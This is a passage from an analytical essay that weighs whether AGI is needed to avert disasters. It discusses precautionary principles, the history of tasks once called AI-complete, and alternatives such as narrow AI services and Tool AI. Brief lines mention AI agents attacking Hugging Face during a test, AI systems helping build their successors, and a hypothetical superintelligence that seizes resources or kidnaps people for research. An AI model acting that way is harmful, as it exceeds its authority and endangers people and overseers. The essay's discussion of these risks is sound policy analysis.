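Until critics get such estimates, they need only say that the claim is unproven. Once they have them, "something narrower will turn up" is no better than "AGI will think of something". A critic should then name a method and say what it would cost, when it would be finished and who would have to agree to it. Arcuri proposes a similar division of the burden of proof for risk, in which the firm provides information about its activity and those who want to regulate it provide at least some evidence that it might cause serious harm. The critic still has the easier job, because one good alternative is enough to refute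 the claim that only AGI can solve the problem.

### Precaution, weak and strong

Many people who worry about AI would assign the burden of proof using the precautionary principle, which is roughly "better safe than sorry" applied to regulation. The principle grew partly out of cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, by which time it was often too late to prevent the damage.

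Governments agreed to the weak version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the weak version, a company can't use doubts about whether AGI is dangerous as an excuse to skip affordable safety measures. The strong version requires the company to show that AGI is safe before building it.

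The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, but argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version "leads in no direction at all" because there are risks on every side. *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) gives the example of drug testing, where long trials protect people from bad medicines but also keep good medicines from people who are dying. Sunstein also discusses a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually, though in the worst case the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year. Some economists think that regulation also causes deaths by making people poorer. On the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, one death for every $7 million, spending $200 million could kill about 30 people. He doesn't endorse that figure,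 but if it is plausible, a regulator who must avoid every plausible risk can neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone.

His objection applies to AGI. If AGI might cause a catastrophe and might also prevent one, the strong version rules out both building it and refusing to build it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel gives probably the most careful reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He admits that the usual answers fail. Requiring a minimum of evidence doesn't help when the dangers on both sides meet it. Looking at only one danger is arbitrary, as when a doctor prescribes antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection and ignores the resistant bacteria that this practice breeds. Steel instead sets two conditions. The first, "consistency", is that a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if it doesn't also count against it. The second, "efficiency", is that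 people should choose the least costly precaution that passes the first.

The precautionary rule "ban anything that might possibly lead to irreversible harm" fails because it would ban AGI but also rule out the ban, which might possibly lead to irreversible harm if AGI would have stopped a pandemic. Steel gives a different version as an illustration: if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, substitute an alternative where feasible. Under this rule, someone who wants to restrict AGI needs evidence that AGI will do such harm. An opponent needs evidence of the same quality that the restriction will do such harm, which depends largely on whether anything else would avert the disaster. The claim that AGI is needed is therefore part of the precautionary argument, and has to meet the same standard of evidence as the claim that AGI is dangerous.

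The test also works in the other direction. Someone who wants to build AGI as a precaution against pandemics has to show that AGI doesn't fail the same standard. Steel makes a similar point about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the principle can't justify a preemptive war if no version of it can consistently recommend one.

This keeps the principle from contradicting itself, though people will still disagree over what counts as evidence. Sunstein might say that Steel is now weighing one risk against another, which is what Sunstein wanted in the first place.

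### The case for letting people go ahead

Max More, a philosopher and advocate of technological progress, proposes the opposite default in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He argues that freedom to innovate is valuable, so the burden of proof belongs to those who want to restrict it. He thinks that widespread use of the precautionary principle in the past would have left people without X-rays, electricity or chlorinated water.

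He is right that the harm from losing a cure is as real as the harm from a side effect, even though nobody can identify the patients the cure would have saved. He is also right that natural risks deserve the same treatment as technological ones, because a death from a virus matters as much as a death caused by a machine. People who would halt AGI should therefore count the deaths it might have prevented, weighted by a realistic probability.

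More's principle still requires a comparison with other methods. He tells decision makers to "consider all reasonable alternative actions, including no action" and to choose disinterested experts. The Wingspread group also wanted the full range of alternatives examined, including no action. The two camps disagree about nearly everything else, but both would reject a claim that only AGI will work if it came without such a comparison.

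His principle is less convincing for irreversible disasters. He generally prefers to let people act, learn from the results and compensate anyone they harm, which requires survivors who can learn and be compensated. He partly allows for this by accepting restrictions when an activity has a significant probability of severe harm, and by ranking irreversible harms above temporary ones. A follower of More could therefore support limits on AGI if the evidence of danger was good enough. The main disagreement with the Wingspread group is about what to do without such evidence.

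### Arming the future

Engineers have already had much of this argument over geoengineering. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, revived the idea of cooling the planet by putting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. He thought cutting emissions was by far the better method, but called the hope that the world would do it "a pious wish".

Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out the argument for researching geoengineering. Cutting emissions is best, but there has been little progress and there is little reason to expect more. Some decades from now, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad. People won't be able to choose it unless scientists start serious research soon, so scientists should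 start. Schmidt's bet is close to this argument, with AGI in place of geoengineering.

Gardiner's best objection is that preparing for an emergency is different from being in one. If a child is drowning in a pond, you pull the child out without asking how it happened, but if you are worried that a child might fall in next year, you can build a wall. Likewise, people who fear a climate emergency could fund a crash programme for very cheap clean energy, stockpile solar panels, or set up an international programme for refugees. The argument for geoengineering leaves out these options by starting from a moment when only two choices remain. The objection applies fully to AI, because nobody who says "we will need AGI" is at that moment yet.

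He also asks why politics would manage geoengineering research sensibly if it is too broken to deliver clean energy, adaptation or compensation. This objection applies only partly to AGI. Private companies are building AI with their own money, so AGI doesn't need a vote as a carbon tax does. But someone still has to carry out its answers, and the same doubt applies to that step.

Gardiner also worries, as he reports many people do, that research on a rescue makes the emergency more likely, because politicians who expect a rescue feel less pressure to prevent the emergency. A senator who believes that robots will pay off the debt has one less reason to vote for a tax. Gardiner doesn't measure the size of this effect, and it would be a mistake to assume that it is large for AI.

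Gardiner's point about responsibility fits climate change and public debt, but hardly fits an asteroid. The emergency Crutzen describes would come from the present generation's own failure to cut emissions, and Gardiner thinks that people who endanger others through a moral failure owe them much more than a nasty way out. They may owe compensation, or have to bear some of the risk themselves.

The cases differ in two important ways. First, hardly anyone wants sulphates in the stratosphere for their own sake, whereas supporters of AGI expect cures and wealth from it even if no disaster comes. They can therefore deny that AGI is an evil and argue that it is good on balance, without claiming that only AGI can avert a disaster. Second, the argument for AGI is weaker than the argument for sulphates, because large volcanic eruptions have shown that sulphates cool the planet and nothing comparable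 shows that an AGI would bring down emissions.

Gardiner concludes that the argument for geoengineering research is far from decisive, though not that the research is wrong. He also concludes that people should be suspicious of the argument because it is so convenient for those who would rather not cut emissions.

### Comparing the risks

How much AGI would reduce a risk depends on the baseline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance over the next hundred years if nobody does anything. The best other methods, seriously tried, would reduce that to 6%. AGI would reduce it to 5%, whether or not people also use the other methods.

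AGI should be compared with the best other methods, not with doing nothing. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10% if people do nothing, 6% with the best other methods, and 5% with AGI. A supporter of AGI may say that it halves the risk, but it reduces the risk by only one percentage point compared with the other methods. If there is also a 2% chance that AGI itself causes a disaster just as bad, the total risk with AGI is about 7%, which is better than doing nothing but worse than using the other methods.

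The verdict can change again if people are unlikely to use the other methods. If the chance that they use them is *p*, the risk without AGI is 10 − 4*p* percent. This equals 7% when *p* is 75%, so AGI is the better choice if *p* is lower than that. If *p* is 25%, the risk without AGI is 9%, and someone as pessimistic as Schmidt has a reasonable argument.

But he has to apply the same pessimism to AGI. If there is also only a 25% chance that people carry out what the AGI recommends, AGI reduces the original risk by 1.25 percentage points instead of 5. Adding the 2% risk from AGI itself brings the total to 10.75%, which is worse than doing nothing. The argument from political failure works only if people will adopt AGI's answers more readily than the existing ones.

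| Option | Risk of the disaster | Risk from AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Best other methods, certain use | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| Best other methods, 25% chance of use | 9% | 0 | 9% |
| AGI, certain use | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| AGI, 25% chance of use | 8.75% | 2% | 10.75% |

A government that could use the other methods should compare AGI with 6%, because *p* is largely its own decision.

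Real estimates would be much rougher than these, and the likely error in any guess about AGI is far larger than the one-point advantage. A realistic range for the risk from AGI might easily include values that support either conclusion. The two disasters may also differ in severity. A 2% chance that everybody dies is much worse than a 2% chance of a debt crisis, so adding the two probabilities as if the outcomes were equally bad would be misleading.

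### Does it matter who says it?

Schmidt has a lot of money in AI. Marcus points this out near the start of *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* and asks readers to take the conflict of interest seriously. How much it should count depends on whether Schmidt is giving testimony or an argument. Testimony relies on the speaker's judgement. If an investor would praise AI whether or not it could fix the climate, his praise is almost no evidence either way. An argument has premises that other people can check, and its quality doesn't depend on who makes it. Schmidt's remark was mostly testimony, since he said which bet he would rather make but gave no odds.

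Beyond the question of money, Marcus objects that AI was already consuming energy but had not yet delivered most of its promised benefits, and that Schmidt lumps together different kinds of AI. The chatbots that use most of the power are, in his view, unlikely to do much for the climate, and the specialised systems that might help get much less funding. He wants independent scientists to estimate the odds and costs, and to ask whether Schmidt's technology is the best one for the job or just the most readily available.

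Part of Marcus's argument is out of date. He wrote before GPT-5 and cited language models' failure on river-crossing puzzles, which is poor evidence about Astra. His point about lumping still stands, because it concerns which system is suited to the work. Marcus has interests of his own, including his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which are a reason to check his argument too.

### The calls to slow down

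In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, who are among the people with the largest stakes in AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signers wanted the option to slow down, and hadn't given up on AI's benefits.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time making AI safer. He did not ask companies to stop training models. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports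 that Altman agreed about the need to pace the frontier and that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". Musk also backed Amodei, though Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead.

Amodei concedes that developing AI quickly has drawbacks and that its benefits can be delayed a little. This makes it harder to argue, as Schmidt did, that limiting AI is a worse bet than leaving it unrestricted. But Amodei does not concede that people could do without advanced AI. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would deprive humanity of those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

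Hassabis also isn't contradicting himself when he supports a slower pace after saying that we need the cavalry. Someone can think that AGI is necessary and still want it later, unless the disaster is very close. In the invented example, suppose that nobody will use the other methods, so that AGI removes five percentage points of risk spread evenly over a hundred years. A two-year delay gives up about a tenth of a point of that reduction. If the extra time halves the 2% risk from AGI, it removes one point of risk, ten times as much. This calculation leaves out the people who would die of curable diseases during the delay, a loss that Bostrom has tried to estimate.

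Amodei wants to change present practice, so he must provide evidence too. He points to AI systems that help build their successors, and to the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because researchers couldn't learn much about how powerful models go wrong from the weak ones of the time. He also proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access, and Altman has promised to let them in. They could provide some of the missing evidence on safety, but their job doesn't include finding out whether a narrower system would cure the same diseases.

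His motives have drawn the same suspicion as Schmidt's. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the theory that the essay is marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, but sensibly examines the proposal anyway. A leading AI company might also want everyone to slow down so that it can keep its lead. Alberto reports that Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. People who want to slow AI down therefore have to estimate their own *p*, the chance that governments and companies will do it.

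## Which tasks were thought to need general intelligence, and what solved them?

People have claimed for decades that certain tasks need general intelligence, and machines now do many of those tasks. The record of those claims can help us judge newer ones like Musk's, although it is easy to overinterpret.

Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if they think solving it is as hard as building general intelligence. Most accounts credit the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who adapted it in the 1980s from "NP-complete". Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, but nobody has proved anything similar about AI-complete problems. Someone who calls translation AI-complete is guessing that no program could translate really well unless it could also do nearly everything else people do with their minds.

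The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gave vision and natural language as examples of tasks that need general intelligence. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, still listed both. They added computer network security, arguing that malicious people can misuse any tool that lacks a degree of human-like awareness. They also noted that chess, Go and poker had once seemed to need general intelligence, and repeated a joke among researchers that a problem stops being about AGI once somebody solves it.

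People usually tell that joke against sceptics who raise the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it. But if a champion chess program can only play chess, it is reasonable to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter made a more definite guess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He thought that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but that only programs with general intelligence would do it. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

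IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, though it could only play chess. Before each move, it searched through possible sequences of its own moves and Kasparov's replies. IBM had built 480 chips only to generate and score chess positions, and together they could examine about 200 million positions a second. Each position's score was a sum of points for features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. Deep Blue then worked backwards from the scores, assuming each player would choose the best move, and dropped any line once it found a reply that ruled it out. Grandmasters helped the engineers tune the scoring and choose the openings.

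After Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared the program to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings.

His original guess went wrong because he reasoned from how people play. A person can't examine millions of positions, so a strong player needs good judgement about which few to consider, but a machine that can examine millions needs much less. It's easy to make the same mistake about batteries or vaccines. Even if progress now depends on brilliant chemists, it doesn't follow that a machine would have to be one.

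### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could usually read the chain's sequence easily, but finding its shape took expensive equipment and often years of work, so they wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. They couldn't try every possibility, because an average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, according to Hassabis in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

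AlphaFold 2 learned which protein shapes are plausible by training on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out. DeepMind tested it in 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to how much of the chain lies close to its true position, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest group of proteins its median was 87, compared with just under 60 for DeepMind's earlier version in 2018.

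DeepMind then used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins in a year. This is perhaps the best example of narrow AI doing something people badly wanted, but it isn't quite a case of a failed prediction like Hofstadter's, because protein structure was never on the standard lists of AI-complete problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, did describe a smarter-than-human AI solving protein folding in a 2008 essay, as a step towards building molecular machines, but he didn't say that only such an AI could solve it.

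AlphaFold 2 also left much of the problem unsolved. Hassabis calls its output a "static snapshot", whereas real proteins move and change shape as they work. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. AlphaFold 3 models interactions between pairs of molecules, but cells contain cascades of interactions among many molecules, and Hassabis still describes a realistic virtual cell as a dream. He hopes such a model would speed up drug development, though other steps in that process are also slow. AlphaFold could not have come much earlier, however clever its designers, because it learned from structures that biologists had spent thirty to forty years collecting, and Hassabis says these were "just about enough".

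### Weather

Forecasters traditionally divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the equations of physics to calculate how each part will change. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned to forecast from 39 years of past weather instead of using these equations. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the best physics-based model on about 90% of the 1,380 measures tested.

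Weather agencies now use such models for their daily forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics model in February 2025, and reported that it outperformed the physics model by up to 20% on some measures. The US weather agency followed in December 2025 with a version of GraphCast further trained on the agency's own data. It said a forecast took 0.3% of the computing power of its usual model, but the first version was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones. Researchers led by Zhongwei Zhang found in 2025 that physics models were still better at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. This is a serious weakness, because people most need warnings when the weather is unlike anything in the past data.

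The specialised models also depend on the older physics models, which helped to produce the 39 years of training data. Physics models also still turn scattered readings from satellites and weather stations into the starting point for most AI forecasts. A general-purpose chatbot asked about the weather normally looks up somebody else's forecast.

Hassabis tells Manyika that he looks for three things in a problem before applying today's AI to it: a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Chess and protein structure have all three. Weather forecasting has plenty of data, and anyone can check a forecast the next day.

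### Translation and programming

In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no machine would translate as well as a good human translator. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a fountain pen, but a dictionary and a grammar don't contain that information. Bar-Hillel thought a translation machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia, which nobody could supply.

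Specialised programs became useful translators without general intelligence. In 2016 Google Translate switched to neural networks trained on large collections of translated sentences, and the results were good enough for millions of people to use every day. General-purpose models then overtook these programs. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for most of the language pairs. The organisers subtitled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" (MT is machine translation). Bar-Hillel was right that translators need to know a lot about the world, but wrong that machines couldn't acquire that knowledge. They acquired it by training on an enormous amount of text.

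OpenAI has compared specialised and general-purpose models fairly directly in programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it built o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with hand-written strategies for producing many candidate programs and choosing which to submit. That system finished in the 49th percentile under contest rules. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported that its later general-purpose model o3 reached the gold-medal standard on the same contest without the hand-written strategies. This suggests that the strategies helped less than another round of general training, although o3 was a stronger model to begin with, so the result doesn't show that specialising was useless.

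These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of AI-completeness. If language were AI-complete, a system that translated and conversed well could do everything else too. GPT-5 did both, and Hendrycks and colleagues still gave it only 57% on their test for AGI. A defender of the idea could reply that the models don't truly understand language, but would then have to define understanding as something more than translating, summarising and answering questions well.

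### Mathematics

Google DeepMind tried both kinds of system on the International Mathematical Olympiad within a year of each other. The contest gives the world's best school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems, worth 42 points in total. In 2024 DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2, which does only geometry, and AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, but took up to three days on some problems.

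In 2025 a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points and reaching the gold-medal standard. Gemini worked in ordinary language from start to finish, according to DeepMind's July 2025 announcement. Hassabis tells Manyika that it converted each problem into formal language, but that describes AlphaProof better. DeepMind had specially prepared the Gemini model by giving it a collection of good solutions and extra training on mathematical reasoning.

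Progress since then has been very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra's score is for a corrected version with 43 problems. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early score may have been a little too low, but that explains very little of the rise. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

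On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how far the distribution of prime numbers can differ from mathematicians' estimates. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper.

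A Lean proof can still mislead if the code states the wrong theorem, contains a hidden assumption or exploits a bug in the checking program. Volunteers tested for all of these within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several checking programs written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude again to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed.

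The proof is therefore very probably correct. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* says that nobody should treat it as confirmed yet, which is fair if confirmation means that mathematicians have read and accepted it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

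Mathematicians are still trying to understand the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide does not fully prove thirteen steps in ordinary mathematical terms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which AI helped to write and no independent person has fully reviewed. The most recent attempt is a six-page note that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted on 2 December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says the note sets out the central idea without the mass of computational detail.

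De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something is a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it, so the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved. They have a point about what mathematicians want, since hard problems are valuable partly for the new ideas people must find to solve them. But claims that AI is needed to avert a disaster are different, because a solution can work without anybody understanding it. If a program designed a vaccine that worked in trials, patients would take it before anybody understood the design.

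### Who found the answer?

Alpöge had been preparing for the Riemann Hypothesis since he was a student, and he steered the work, so the proof isn't a clear case of AI doing something people couldn't. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so he looked for a substitute and found one in a chain of mathematical transformations. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be, and says he is not yet expert in the parts that came from Claude.

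He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing power he used. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* rightly concludes that it's unclear exactly who did what, but that Claude was not working on its own. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

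Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another possible proof appeared. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called the argument credible and without major gaps, although Masullo himself said the draft was not fit to submit. TechRadar reports that several people have since used AI to find potential problems in it. If Masullo can repair the draft, then AI wasn't needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though a proof using AI came first. If he can't, that wouldn't show AI was needed, because another mathematician or another method might still succeed without it.

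A dispute about an enzyme raises the same difficulty. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have "helped", as Anthropic put it, after the group had done most of the work.

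Whether the enzyme is good evidence that AI was needed depends on what the Copenhagen group would have found without Claude, and how soon. If they were a month from the answer, Claude saved them a month. Its contribution was much larger if they had been stuck for two years, though another biologist might also have got them moving again. An announcement that credits Claude with the discovery leaves out the four years of work, which are the best evidence of what the group would have done without it.

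Credit can also be hard to divide when several groups are close to a result. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results after about a year of work. Neither team can easily claim that the answer would not have been found without its work.

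### What the record can show

General-purpose models have beaten specialised systems at translation, programming contests and olympiad mathematics, but that doesn't show that only a general system could have done so. In 2024 the specialised olympiad systems were one point short of gold, and might well have reached it with another year of work. AI companies have put most of their money into general-purpose models, which they can sell for many uses, so we would expect those models to solve many tasks first even if specialised systems could have solved them too. Some results also depend on both kinds of system. Alpöge's result depended on a general-purpose model, but mathematicians believe it because of proof checkers like the one inside Lean, which can only check formal arguments. This matters for proposals to build only narrower systems, because a narrow tool may do much of the work without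 getting the credit.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Until AGI exists, nobody can confirm that a task needs it, so the claim can only be refuted, when a narrower system does the task, or stay unsettled. Suppose people said that thirty tasks needed AGI, and narrow systems have since done twelve of them. Every settled claim would be false, even if the other eighteen were all true.

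Selective memory makes this worse. People retell Hofstadter's guess because Deep Blue refuted it publicly against a world champion. They are less likely to retell a claim from 1985 that a task was AI-complete if machines still can't do it. Nobody seems to have made a fair count, which would start with a list of claims written down at the time, including the dull ones, and record how many are still open.

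AI companies' successes have a similar problem. A company can try its model on a thousand problems and announce only the ones it solves, so outsiders can't calculate how often it fails. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the Riemann hypothesis is different. One could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously capable AI. Bostrom used it as an example in *Superintelligence* in 2014. These predictions are a good answer to the suspicion that somebody chose the problem afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a specialised system, or Masullo, could have solved it.

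Experts also underestimated general-purpose models. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Understanding AI also reports that a panel of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. Since Hofstadter underestimated a narrow machine and Tao underestimated a general one working with a person, their errors don't favour either side in the argument about AGI. They are reasons to be modest about what kind of system an unsolved problem needs.

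In nearly all of the solved tasks, somebody could check an answer quickly and easily. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which is close to Hassabis's requirement for a clear measure of success. Designing a material that conducts electricity better probably meets that requirement, once a laboratory can make samples fast enough. Getting a legislature to raise taxes and keep them raised for thirty years doesn't, because the test takes thirty years and nobody can repeat it with a different legislature.

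## Could narrower AI systems do the work of a general one?

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but biologists chose the problem, collected the data and decided what to do with the answers. Someone who says that only AGI can solve a problem can therefore accept everything AlphaFold has done and still argue that no narrow program does all the different jobs that research requires. Several researchers have proposed ways to do all these jobs without AGI, or at least without the kind of AGI that worries them. Some would use narrower systems, while others would use a broad system but limit its freedom to act.

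The proposals are easier to compare using a hypothetical project in which a team wants to know why a cheap sodium battery loses a fifth of its capacity after 300 charges. Someone has to choose that question over others, think of possible causes, design an experiment to tell them apart, run it, and interpret the result.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI, which he objects to, as a single agent (a system that pursues goals by taking actions) that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, with limited resources and a definite end. Building new services is itself a service. When people need a program that doesn't exist, other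 programs help them design, train and test it. The collection could eventually cover every task, though no single program in it would.

He thinks people find this hard to picture because humans learn and work with the same brain. But if a drug stopped an expert from forming new memories, she would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate learning from working by training a system, freezing it and then releasing it. A very skilled system therefore doesn't have to change itself while it works, and testers can examine the same version that customers use.

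A system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A translation program might work better with knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

Drexler uses medical research as an example. Other writers had worried that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that developers would be unlikely to treat cancer research as one task for one machine, because it consists of many jobs, from modelling cells to comparing grant proposals. AI could do most of them. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, as laws and institutional rules usually already require.

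In the battery project, one service might estimate how useful it would be to answer each of several questions, and a manager would choose which to pursue. A second service would suggest causes, and competing services would look for flaws in its suggestions. Others would design the experiment and analyse the data. People would approve the budget and anything hazardous, then decide whether to change the battery. They would do little of the daily work, but they would still choose the goals and have a veto.

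Drexler doesn't think this gives up any useful ability. He agrees that a large enough collection of services would amount to a general system, and the "comprehensive" in his name for it means much the same as the "general" in AGI. By the usual definition, the finished collection is arguably an AGI, which limits what we can learn from his proposal about whether AGI is necessary. He has a good reply to the claim that only a single autonomous agent can cure cancer, but none to the claim that curing cancer takes general ability, whether it comes from one agent or many services.

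A partial collection of narrow AI services is a better alternative to AGI than a complete one. The battery project might need a dozen services, and the team wouldn't have to wait for unrelated ones, such as a service that composes symphonies.

He also argued that building one system with every ability would be harder than building the abilities separately. Large language models have badly weakened that argument. The same model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and general-purpose models have overtaken specialised ones at several tasks. But they have also made specialised services easier to build, because a developer can train a general-purpose model further for one job.

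Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he worries that many services working together could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Advanced services would also make AGI easier to build, and he expects people to build it unless somebody actively prevents it.

### Leaving out one of three properties

Aguirre defines more exactly what to avoid. He distinguishes autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). The AGI he wants governments to prevent combines high levels of all three.

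He worries least about systems with only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can't do much else, and a small language model covers many subjects without being very good at any. Systems with two of these properties, such as a brilliant general system that answers questions but takes no action, are more useful and need much more care. He calls the controllable systems on the safe side of the line "Tool AI".

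Aguirre would also combine narrow programs, modest general-purpose models and ordinary software, which could pass work to each other in a form that people can follow. The combined system might be very capable even though no part came close to AGI. He cites Drexler's services as a detailed version of this idea. He adds that people should make the important decisions, and that any part acting on its own should come with a numerical limit on its chance of failure and a reason to believe that limit. He hopes that software will eventually prove such limits mathematically, as it can now for short programs and simple properties. Proving anything comparable about a large neural network would be far harder, and he admits that the plan is very ambitious.

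With these tools, a chemist would choose the battery question herself. A language model would suggest causes, and a program trained on materials data would estimate how fast each could wear out the battery. She would pick the experiment, let a robot run it within fixed limits, and review the results with the language model's help.

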